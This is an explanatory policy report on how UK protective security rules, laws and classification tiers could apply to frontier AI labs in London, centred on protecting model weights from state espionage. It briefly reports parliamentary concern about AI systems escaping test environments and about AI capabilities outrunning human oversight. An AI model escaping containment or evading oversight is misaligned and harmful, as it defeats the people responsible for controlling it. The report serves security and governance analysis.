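# Applying UK protective security rules to frontier AI labs in London

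## The bodies, rules and assets involved

Protective security means the physical, personnel and cyber measures that guard people, sites and information against spies, thieves and saboteurs. The United Kingdom has long applied it to private firms that hold government secrets, mostly defence contractors. The government clears the firm's premises, vets the staff who need access and writes security terms into the contract. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now hold material that a foreign intelligence service might want as much as a weapons design. Three of these labs work in London. As of December 2026, the government has not published a scheme that applies the contractor rules to them, so any account of what the rules would require of them relies partly on existing texts and partly on inference.

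The three labs are Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Anthropic and OpenAI are US companies with London offices, which the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) described as "significant". In all three cases, British officials would deal with the London premises of a business that answers to owners or directors in the United States.

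### What a lab has that is worth stealing

The obvious target is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model, given enough computing power, without paying to train it. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A thief who also had the training code, the software that turns data and computing time into weights, could build further models as well as run the stolen one.

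Research secrets are harder to define. They include the methods that work, the ones that failed after months of effort, and the tricks that make training cheaper. Much of this is in employees' heads, so they can take it out of the building without touching a computer. Unreleased models are the last asset, and their number may grow. In October 2026 the government told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A model that a lab holds back for that reason still exists as files on its computers, and keeping it from outsiders then depends mostly on the lab's security.

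It is less clear how long such secrets stay valuable. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone may download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. By that measure, a spy who steals the weights of a newly released closed model gains roughly half a year over a rival who waits for an open model to match it. A submarine design stays valuable for longer. But AISI's comparison covers only cyber skills, and it counts from public release, so stealing a model before its release would give a longer lead.

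In a statement on the cyber security of AI published by the UK Parliament, ministers cited government research that had found "clear and specific risks to the security of AI models and systems".

### Who might steal it

On 13 October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in an annual speech that any tech start-up should "expect to be spied on by foreign actors and sort your cybersecurity" (Koopman, 2026, *'Expect to be spied on'*). He also described a fourfold rise in threats from hostile states, including Russia, Iran and China (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*).

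Since the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments have expelled about 1,000 Russian officials from embassies, and McCallum said that Russia now has to rely on local volunteers and criminal proxies. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that Iran, which also works through criminals, has begun to aim at "harder targets, like military sites". A lab that watches only for hackers abroad or foreign diplomats would miss someone whom a foreign service pays to get a job as a cleaner or befriend an engineer.

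The speech is good evidence that MI5 expects state espionage against British technology companies, but weaker evidence about model weights in particular. The warning went to start-ups in general, and press accounts of McCallum's remarks on AI mostly concern other dangers: terrorists using it for reconnaissance or to design pathogens, personalised propaganda, and the risk from AI itself.

### Who does what

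The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, sets protective security policy. Its Government Security Group is responsible for GovS 007, the security standard that departments follow and that a contractor's site must meet before it can hold secret material.

The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC), named in older documents as the Principal Security Advisor of Defence Equipment and Support, is part of the Ministry of Defence and works directly with contractors. It helps them obtain site clearance and supplies them with security policy. Most of its advisers are assigned by region, and London and the South East form one region. ISAC covers the defence industry, which is one reason an AI lab may never have come across it.

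UK Security Vetting (UKSV) carries out background checks on individuals. The government moved it from the Ministry of Defence to the Cabinet Office in 2020 to bring vetting policy and day-to-day vetting closer together, according to UKSV's *About us* page.

Two advisory bodies belong to the intelligence agencies. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, advises on physical and personnel security, including doors, visitors, hiring and insiders. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on computers and networks. Neither clears company sites or staff, and companies can follow their advice without a government contract.

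AISI is the newest of the group and the one the labs know best. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it to put national security and crime at the centre of its work (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Its more than 100 technical specialists test advanced models, some of them before release. In October 2026 they were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to a written statement to MPs by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). AISI studies what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, but it does not clear buildings or vet employees.

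These bodies already work together on AI. Koopman reports that MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to assess threats from AI, drawing on expertise from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency.

### Where DSIT's work went in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, a lab's main contact in government was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed AISI. A new Prime Minister then abolished DSIT and redistributed its functions. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a July 2026 fact sheet, describes most of the new arrangement, including some units that came from the Cabinet Office rather than DSIT.

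| Function | Where the July 2026 changes put it |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, AISI | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) |
| Telecoms, online safety, Government Digital Service | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
| Investment Security Unit (previously in the Cabinet Office) | BIST |
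| Security vetting operations (previously in the Cabinet Office) | OneGov Delivery Agency, a new arm's-length body in the "Cabinet Office family" |

DSIT's work was split between departments, but the Cabinet Office matters most for a frontier lab because it now has AI strategy and AISI as well as protective security policy. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance sits above the departments and reports directly to the Prime Minister, and Narayan attends cabinet. An official who wanted to apply the contractor rules to AI labs would find most of the policy levers in one department, which was not the case a year earlier. The exception is the Investment Security Unit, which administers the National Security and Investment Act, the law that lets ministers examine and block company takeovers. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* confirms that the unit has gone to the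 business department.

It remains unclear which bodies are now responsible for vetting and cyber policy. Civil Service World's *Key officials appointed to lead No.10 North and OneGov Delivery Agency* named Clive Maxwell, a senior energy official, as the new agency's head, yet in late October the Cabinet Office still listed UKSV among its own groups. That list may be out of date, since it also included the Public Sector Fraud Authority, which the July changes moved to the Department for Work and Pensions. *Cyber profession plans unveiled* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DSIT took over cross-government cyber security from the Cabinet Office in 2025, but the July fact sheet does not mention this responsibility. DCMS issued the October announcement on AI and cyber defence jointly with the Cabinet Office, AISI and the NCSC, which suggests that at least part of the work moved to DCMS.

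Anyone reading older material should translate as they go. Even the description attached to AISI's own website still places the institute in DSIT.

### Clearing a site, clearing a person, certifying a system

A company's "clearance" can refer to three separate approvals, each with its own procedure.

A Facility Security Clearance (FSC), known until recently as List X, means that the government has assessed particular premises and found them fit to hold, process or manufacture material at SECRET, the middle of its three classifications, or above. According to the guidance page for the Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, the contractor must have a contract at SECRET or above and must either do the work or keep the classified information on its own premises. It also needs a sponsor, usually the body that places the contract. The sponsor can be the Ministry of Defence,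 another government department, a company that already holds an FSC and wants a subcontractor, NATO, or a foreign government.

Individuals are approved through national security vetting. UK Security Vetting's guide for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, lists five main levels: the Accreditation Check, the Counter Terrorist Check, Level 1B, the Security Check and Developed Vetting. Applicants also need a basic pre-employment check, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard. The vetting questions cover family, work history, past addresses and criminal convictions, and at the higher levels also money and life experiences. UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained* describes the result as the start of a dialogue about risk that continues for as long as the person holds the clearance. The government also approves how a contractor manages its vetted staff, through Industry Personnel Security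 Assurance (IPSA), which a firm can hold without a cleared site.

Computer systems need a separate approval, traditionally called accreditation, which is a formal decision that a system may handle material up to a given classification. ISAC does not handle accreditation for defence contractors, and refers sites that have accredited systems to CyDR, the ministry's cyber defence and risk team.

Suppose an engineer at a London lab passes Developed Vetting to advise a ministry. The engineer may then read secret papers in the ministry's building, but may not take them back to the lab, because the lab's office has no Facility Security Clearance (FSC). If the office gains one, the papers can go into its safe, but the engineer still cannot type their contents into the lab's ordinary network, because nobody has approved that network for the purpose. Network approval is likely to be the most difficult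 of the three for an AI lab, because its valuable assets are on computers, many of them in data centres far from London.

### The government's secrets and the company's property

These arrangements start with a secret that belongs to the government. Ordinarily, a ministry that wants a firm to build or study something sensitive offers it a contract along with a security aspects letter, which lists the parts of the work graded OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above. The firm confirms in writing that it understands the letter and will carry out its terms. If the work is at SECRET and has to happen on the firm's premises, the ministry sponsors an FSC. The firm's special obligations take effect only once the ministry has given this written notice, and the Ministry of Defence describes the letter as the legal instrument by which a contractor may face prosecution under the Official Secrets Act.

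The contractor rules treat a lab's model weights as ordinary commercial data, even though they may be among the most sought-after files in the country. The lab made them with its own staff and its investors' money, and no ministry has written a letter grading them.

A lab cannot volunteer for a facility security clearance (FSC), which is not available on request, and a company with no contract involving SECRET material has nothing to be cleared for. If a lab took on classified work for the Ministry of Defence and cleared a floor of its London office to do it, the clearance would protect the ministry's material. The contract's security terms would apply to the lab's weights only if the security aspects letter covered them. The government would also have less bargaining power over a frontier lab than over a defence supplier. A supplier accepts intrusive conditions to get the work, but a frontier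 lab earns its revenue from customers around the world and can keep its weights in another country.

Frontier AI labs also differ from contractors in that the state asks to see their secrets instead of giving them its own. Narayan told MPs in October that ministers had spent the previous weeks working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. A government that has to negotiate for access is poorly placed to dictate the labs' security measures, at least without a new law.

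Whether the state should want to do so is debatable. Labs have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights and know their own systems better than any inspector, which is an argument for leaving them alone. But a lab bears only part of the loss if its weights are stolen. A hostile state could use a stolen model that is good at breaking into networks to attack a hospital or power company, which had no say in how much the lab spent on security. Narayan said in the same statement that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their technology. The remark was about the behaviour of AI systems and did not mention theft, but the reasoning applies fairly well to theft too.

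The mismatch is also only partial. NPSA and the NCSC can already advise a lab, whoever owns the secrets. The criteria for vetting are slightly broader than those for site clearance, at least on paper. UKSV's guide for applicants refers to roles with the government "or an industry partner" that need access to "sensitive information, assets or equipment", which could include weights. But the wording of a guide for applicants is weak support for that reading, and a lab would still need a sponsor willing to certify that the role required clearance. The government would have to give itself a legal interest in how the lab keeps its weights before it could use the stronger measures, site clearance and the threat of prosecution.

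## What could bring a lab under the rules: memoranda, contracts and statutes

The government needs a basis for applying security rules to a company before anyone can clear a lab's office or vet its staff. It can ask the lab to agree, buy something from it under contract, or legislate, and on security it has so far relied on asking.

### Three memoranda without legal force

In 2025 DSIT, which has since been abolished, agreed a memorandum of understanding with each lab. It published *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July, and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December. All three include the words "voluntary, not legally binding".

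| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Parties | DSIT and Anthropic | DSIT and OpenAI | The Secretary of State, for the Crown, and Google LLC of Mountain View, California |
| Duration | None stated | None stated | 36 months from the last signature |
| Security | Continued research with AISI on capabilities and security risks; "securing the supply chain for advanced AI" as a subject to explore | Joint work to understand and reduce security risks; possible work on safeguards | Joint research on safety, security and resilience; AI tools for national cyber defence |
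| Information exchange | Anthropic's data on how people use its models in the economy | Possible new technical information-sharing programme with AISI | Fuller technical exchange with AISI; priority access to frontier models |
| Infrastructure | The UK's "future infrastructure", in the same line as the supply chain | Possible role in AI Growth Zones, areas meant for data centres, and in UK capacity to train and run models | Support for automated research laboratories |
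| Site clearance, staff vetting, protection of weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The line about the supply chain in Anthropic's memorandum comes closest to protective security, but it only names a topic for later discussion. The infrastructure section in OpenAI's could matter more in the long run, because if OpenAI ever trained its next models in Britain, their weights would be there too, and British law would have much more power over them.

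Google LLC, the party to the December memorandum, is the American company through which Alphabet runs most of Google's business. This is useful to an official because Google LLC presumably has authority over the weights wherever the group keeps them, which a British subsidiary might not. But a site clearance concerns particular premises in the UK, so the official would probably also have to deal with the British company that occupies them.

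In its memorandum, Google undertakes to give AISI priority technical access to its models and to exchange information on signs of accelerating AI progress. But the data-handling terms cover only privacy law and personal data, and neither side promises to store the other's technical secrets in any particular way. A separate contract may cover this, since the memorandum allows for binding agreements.

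Ministers and a lab could add a security annex to one of these memoranda within weeks, without going to Parliament. The lab might agree, for example, to follow NPSA's advice or to tell the NCSC about attempted thefts. Because the annex would be voluntary, it could cover weights in a Californian data centre as easily as a server in London, but the lab could withdraw at any time. Someone would first have to settle which department now acts for the government under memoranda that name DSIT. It is probably the Cabinet Office, where AISI now sits.

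Labs have continued to make voluntary pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (4 December 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the principles after King Charles invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. Officials have even less to enforce in them than in a memorandum, because the government did not write them.

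### A contract with secrets in it

The existing process for clearing sites would work unchanged only if a contract brought SECRET material onto a lab's own premises. The public-sector projects that the labs have announced do not seem to meet this condition, each for a different reason.

DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. Anthropic says the assistant will begin with job seekers, offering career advice, pointing them to training and remembering earlier conversations unless they opt out. It will use public guidance and citizens' personal details, which departments would normally handle at OFFICIAL, the lowest classification, under data protection law. Anthropic's engineers are to work alongside civil servants at the Government Digital Service, with the aim that the government can eventually maintain the system without them. The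 project therefore doesn't require Anthropic to hold SECRET material in its London office, even if the assistant grows to serve millions of people.

The cyber-defence programme that ministers announced on 12 October 2026 is a better candidate. In two pilots, government specialists used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. Narayan told MPs that an urgent extension would follow and that work would continue on the highest-risk systems. A department might well classify a list of unfixed vulnerabilities in, say, a border-control system as SECRET.

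Whether that would bring a lab under the rules depends on who sees the list. If civil servants run the model on an approved government system and keep the findings to themselves, the lab's office holds nothing secret and needs no clearance. If the lab's engineers in London study the findings to improve the model, the case for a SECRET contract is strong. Narayan did not name the suppliers or give the classification of the work.

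Later in October, ahead of the Budget, the government announced a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats, part of a £165 million biosecurity initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models, while Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London life sciences start-up, will support the project (Koopman, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*). Some of what the scientists learn about dangerous pathogens could be SECRET. But the credits only let researchers use the models. The secrets would be in the biosecurity laboratory, so the government would have to clear that building. An AI company's own office would need clearing only if its staff took classified work back there.

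Labs are likely to have more opportunities for government work that could bring them under the rules. The Budget put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). OpenAI's memorandum already lists "defence and security" among the areas where it might help departments.

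If a ministry hired a lab to adapt a model for intelligence analysts, and the lab's engineers trained a copy of it on SECRET reports, the adapted weights might reproduce passages from those reports. The ministry would have good reason to list those weights in the security aspects letter, and the lab would have to guard them accordingly. The original weights would contain none of the ministry's information, so even a broad contract would leave them, the lab's most valuable asset, outside the letter and under commercial security.

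Departments could also attach security terms to contracts for work below SECRET. For instance, they could buy AI services only from labs that meet a published standard for protecting model weights. A lab would not gain a clearance this way, but the department could enforce the terms under the contract. The standard could also cover the weights behind the service, which a site clearance for holding a ministry's papers would not.

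### Takeovers and the National Security and Investment Act 2021

Ministers can use the National Security and Investment Act only when someone gains control of a company or an asset. For companies, the usual trigger is a holding that rises past 25% or 50% of the shares or votes, or reaches 75%. A smaller stake counts if it brings material influence over the company's policy. For assets, the trigger is gaining the right to use the asset or to control how others use it. Assets include information of economic value, and the Act lists trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software as examples. Model weights should easily fit that description.

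Buyers must notify the government before they complete certain company acquisitions in sensitive sectors, including AI. The original 2021 regulations define the AI sector by purpose: identifying or tracking people, objects or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. A frontier lab whose models find software flaws would struggle to argue that it falls outside the cyber security category. Ministers may also review deals that don't require notification, generally within five years. This power covers foreign companies that operate in the UK or supply customers there, so it could apply to a change of control at Anthropic or OpenAI in America.

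After a review, ministers may block a deal, undo it, or allow it on conditions. The conditions must be necessary and proportionate to the national security risk the deal creates, but they can be very specific. If a foreign state's investment fund bought 30% of a lab, ministers might require the lab to keep the fund's representatives away from the weights, appoint a person to supervise compliance, and accept regular security audits. A company that breaks an order risks a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison. This statute gives ministers a clearer power than any other now in force to dictate how a particular lab protects particular files.

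No event has triggered the National Security and Investment Act 2021 at these labs. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and ministers cannot use the Act against deals completed before 12 November 2020. Anthropic and OpenAI opened London offices without taking over a British lab. The Act addresses risks from changes in control, although a long-standing owner may be just as able as a new one to move secrets abroad. Ordinary customers also fall outside the Act because they send questions to a model without acquiring rights over its weights.

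The Act is best kept in reserve for the next large investment, or for a deal in which a lab licenses its weights to another company. Even then, ministers could not use a modest transaction to impose a complete security regime, because they would have to show that each condition addressed a risk arising from that deal.

### Theft and the National Security Act 2023

The National Security Act 2023 can protect a lab as a victim of crime but places no duties on it. The Act was passed to modernise espionage law, and one of its offences closely fits the theft of model weights. A person who obtains, copies or discloses a trade secret without authority, and does so for a foreign power or to benefit one, faces up to 14 years in prison. The prosecution must also show that the person knew, or ought to have known, that they had no authority and that a foreign power was involved. The offence would therefore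 cover an engineer who sells training methods to a foreign intelligence service, but not one who takes them to a rival start-up, unless a foreign state backed the rival.

Information is a trade secret under the Act if experts in the field do not generally know it, it has commercial value that would suffer if they did, and its owner could reasonably be expected to take steps to keep it from them. Prosecutors need not prove that the lab actually took such steps. This makes it easier to convict a thief, but it also means that a lab loses nothing under the Act by being careless.

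A more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, concerns "protected information", which is information to which access is restricted, or reasonably should be, to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The government does not have to own the information. Prosecutors could try to argue that a model's weights meet this definition, particularly if the model is exceptionally good at breaking into networks, but their case would be stronger if the government had already formally said that the weights needed protection.

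The Act also makes it an offence to enter a prohibited place without authority, with a much longer sentence for anyone who does so for a purpose prejudicial to the UK. Prohibited places are mostly defence and intelligence sites, and do not include ordinary London offices. Ministers may add others by regulation, taking account of the information and technology kept there. They could in principle designate a lab's office or a data centre that holds model weights. Police could then order people to leave the area and arrest those who refused, but the occupier would not have to improve its own security.

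If a thief acts entirely outside the UK, the trade secrets offence requires a connection with a UK person or company. That connection may well be missing when someone abroad copies files from an American company's server in America.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Unlike the 2023 Act, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place duties on the organisation that holds the information. It would expand the 2018 regulations that set cyber security duties for essential services. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists a version amended in committee in February 2026, another for the Commons report stage in May, and a Lords version in June. On 30 November the Bill was still not law. The Prime Minister's Office promised that the government would pass it and table a further amendment committing ministers to review whether its rules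 should also cover government services.

The government says the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers health, energy and water, and brings in data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It does not list frontier labs. Organisations in scope would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines. A lab with its own large data centre in Britain could therefore have duties for that building, but one that only rents an office in London and computing power elsewhere would not.

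A lab might also come under the rules as a "critical supplier", a business on which regulated services depend heavily. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a law firm's briefing, gives the government's examples, such as companies that provide diagnostics to the National Health Service or chemicals to water companies. A lab whose AI model runs part of a hospital's booking system or a power company's defences would not be very different from these suppliers. More than one regulator could designate the same supplier, in which case they would have to coordinate. The law firm also notes that it is unclear what counts as a "cloud computing service" under the 2018 regulations, which the Bill tries to clarify. This could matter to labs because they sell access to their models over the internet.

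Ministers tabled an amendment on 19 October that has made the question of scope more pressing. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help establish how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment much more broadly. On this reading, if an energy company or data centre uses a model, the model's developer could fall within scope wherever it is based, and the government could then inspect the developer, order tests and impose sanctions.

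Smith is arguing against the clause and has reason to stress its breadth. The two accounts are still compatible, because a government can take wide powers for a narrow stated purpose and decide later how to use them. Labs' obligations would depend on regulations that nobody has yet published.

Two other parts of the Bill may matter more for protecting weights. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, MPs heard in committee that Part 3 would let the Secretary of State bring further sectors into scope and issue a code of practice, and that Part 4 would create a power to give directions on national security grounds. Ministers might therefore be able to regulate frontier AI development without a separate AI Act, but they would have to justify treating it as something the country depends on, then write security duties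 for it. Once a lab was in scope, a national security direction could in theory require it to fix a specific weakness.

That would stretch a law whose main purpose is to keep services running. A spy could copy a model's weights without disrupting service to a hospital that uses it. Regulators used to dealing with power cuts and failed computer systems would need new expertise to judge whether a lab could withstand a sustained attack by a foreign intelligence service. Still, the Bill is well advanced and already provides for regulators, fines and a duty to report, which a new AI law would have to create from scratch.

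### A new AI law

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps this leaves, among them a lack of statutory powers to examine models, weak controls on training and on the use of models inside a lab before release, no compulsory reporting of incidents, and no power to halt deployment. AISI is not a regulator and, as the committee pointed out, depends on voluntary cooperation.

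None of the ten headings concerns theft of weights, though some cover related risks. The committee wants enforceable containment, which means keeping an AI system from escaping its test environment, and many containment measures would also protect against theft. It also wants stronger safeguards before a developer releases a model's weights to the public, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Stolen weights can't be recalled either. The committee's proposed duty on developers to prevent harm might also cover security, if Parliament worded it to include harm done by people who steal a model.

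The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took up several of these ideas on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question prime ministers. He proposed four principles for international agreement:

1. People must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
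4. AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister adds that the independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs". He also wants developers to think about keeping models "in the hands of good actors", which is the closest any of the principles comes to a duty to guard model weights. Embedded experts would create a security problem because they would see a lab's most sensitive work every day. Someone would have to decide who vets them and where they may keep their notes.

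The argument for the principles was mostly about losing control of AI. Burnham quoted a letter in which AISI warned that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, and he told MPs that more AI-assisted cyber-attacks had been reported to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not dwell on foreign spies stealing models. A law that follows his principles closely could therefore give inspectors a right to enter a lab but include few requirements on physical security, staff or model weights, unless someone adds them.

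A law does not seem imminent either. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek international agreement before introducing dedicated domestic legislation. The government hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to set common standards. Burnham calls the intended agreement the Manchester Compact. He has created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

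Parliamentarians have pressed for faster action. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill and a single regulator with enforcement powers, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The same month, peers asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). The government has kept open the option of acting sooner, with Narayan promising in the Cabinet Office's October announcement to "legislate wherever necessary".

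There are decent reasons to wait before legislating. Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, as the committee on business and trade acknowledged. A British law could bind people and premises in London but would struggle to govern servers overseas. Strict rules might also lead developers to withhold models from Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Those figures cover product releases, though, and a rule about how a lab stores its weights need not delay a release.

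The G20 timetable does not remove the drawbacks of waiting. Common standards on testing and transparency may be easier to negotiate than standards on counter-espionage, since British officials worry about some G20 members. Britain could reasonably pursue testing and transparency standards internationally and settle counter-espionage standards at home or with a few allies.

### Choosing a route

The best route depends on what officials want to protect. A contract can already protect government secrets inside a lab. A voluntary annex is the only measure quickly available to every lab for protecting its own weights. Regulations under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill are the most plausible binding successor to the annex. A dedicated Act would be more complete but slower.

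| Route | Legal force | What it reaches | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or amended memorandum | None | Whatever the lab agrees to, including weights held abroad | Weeks or months |
| Contract involving SECRET material | Binding on the contractor | The government's material and the premises that hold it; weights only if the contract's security terms list them | Once a department has suitable work, plus the time to clear the site |
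| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Binding orders, with fines and prison | A company or asset that changes hands, and only the risks from that deal | At the next qualifying deal |
| National Security Act 2023 | Criminal law | Spies, thieves and intruders; no duties on the lab | In force now |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Binding once in force | Essential services, data centres and IT managers; labs if regulators designate them or ministers extend the scope | 2027 at the earliest, after further regulations |
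| New AI statute | Whatever Parliament decides | Potentially London premises, staff and weights; enforcement abroad would be difficult | Probably after the 2027 G20 talks |

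## Choosing a security classification for model weights

Once ministers have a legal basis for protecting a lab's weights, someone has to choose a security classification for them. In the British system, most other decisions follow from the classification, including who may see the weights, which buildings may hold them and which computers may process them. The government has not published a classification for frontier models. *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), the government's January request for ideas from industry, came closest. It listed theft of model weights as a threat and announced a joint research programme by DSIT, AISI and the NCSC to prevent it, but did not assign weights to a tier.

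An official or lab security chief would have to work out a classification for model weights using both the UK government's tiers, designed for government information, and the security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, designed for weights.

### The three British tiers

The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) sorts information into OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Whoever creates a document chooses its tier by considering how much damage its loss would do and who is likely to try to get it.

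OFFICIAL covers most of the information the public sector produces. Losing this information should cause no more than moderate damage, although in exceptional cases it could endanger someone's life. Authors add the marking -SENSITIVE to material that is not for publication and would interest attackers, activists or the media. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material is still classified as OFFICIAL, and the expected attackers are the same.

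The UK government's *Guidance 1.5*, written for departmental security advisers, compares the threat at OFFICIAL to the one a large private company faces. Foreign intelligence services may well target OFFICIAL material, but the government has chosen not to pay for assured protection against their best methods. Instead, it uses commercial security products and tries to make theft slow, expensive and easy to detect.

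A leak of SECRET information could threaten life or seriously damage the UK's security, foreign relations, financial stability or critical national infrastructure, such as the power grid. At this level, departments must expect capable states and some organised crime groups to tailor attacks to the particular target. According to the guidance, the most capable states can still succeed against SECRET systems if they are motivated.

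To be classified TOP SECRET, information must directly support or inform the national security of the UK or its allies and need an extremely high assurance of protection. Departments assume that advanced hostile states will spend heavily over long periods to get it, combining human agents with technical attacks.

| Tier | Harm if lost | Attackers it should hold off | Vetting for regular access | Computers |
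|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL, including OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | Moderate at most, with rare exceptions | Most criminals and hackers; careless or hostile staff | Basic pre-employment check | Commercial products, including cloud services |
| SECRET | Serious damage to national security, infrastructure or prosperity | Capable states, but not the most capable at full effort | Security Check | Accredited systems on dedicated infrastructure, usually with local storage |
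| TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave or long-term damage | The most advanced states | Developed Vetting | Accredited systems on highly secured infrastructure, with the strongest grade of encryption |

### RAND's five levels and their successors

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It divides attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and sets a security level for each class. The report draws on interviews with about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies.

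| Level | Operation it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Commercial security tools, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Industry best practice everywhere; weights kept on servers and off laptops |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Restricted access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
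| SL4 | 100 specialists with state support, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a level at which a defender could "plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve and thought labs would probably need help from national security agencies. The specialists agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a leading state. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best treated as targets informed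 by expert judgement.

The headcounts may also be going out of date. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national American effort to reach SL5, warns that AI models will increasingly make attackers with fewer resources more capable. If software can do the work of dozens of specialists, a criminal group with an SL3 budget could mount an attack that RAND would have placed at SL4.

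The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has begun to turn SL5 into a specification. It brings together security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre companies. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), the group's first draft, would have a lab do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit on that network in "weight enclaves", each confined to one building and running only approved code, with a physical limit on how quickly data could leave.

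The draft's building rules come from those for American intelligence facilities, but the lab takes on the government's role. Its own security chief approves the site, and its own vetting replaces a government clearance. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough against a hostile state, or whether labs would need classified contracts or new legislation.

RAND has since extended its scale to research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five separate levels for the techniques and know-how behind a model. A lab that thought spies were more likely to target its weights than its techniques could reasonably protect the weights at level 4 and the techniques at level 2.

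### Matching the two scales

It makes more sense to compare RAND's levels with the British tiers by the attackers each can be expected to stop than by the attackers each lists. RAND's levels describe the attackers a system should stop, whereas the British tiers also include attackers that the government expects but does not promise to stop. States appear in the threat profile of every British tier, so matching attackers by name alone would pair OFFICIAL with SL5.

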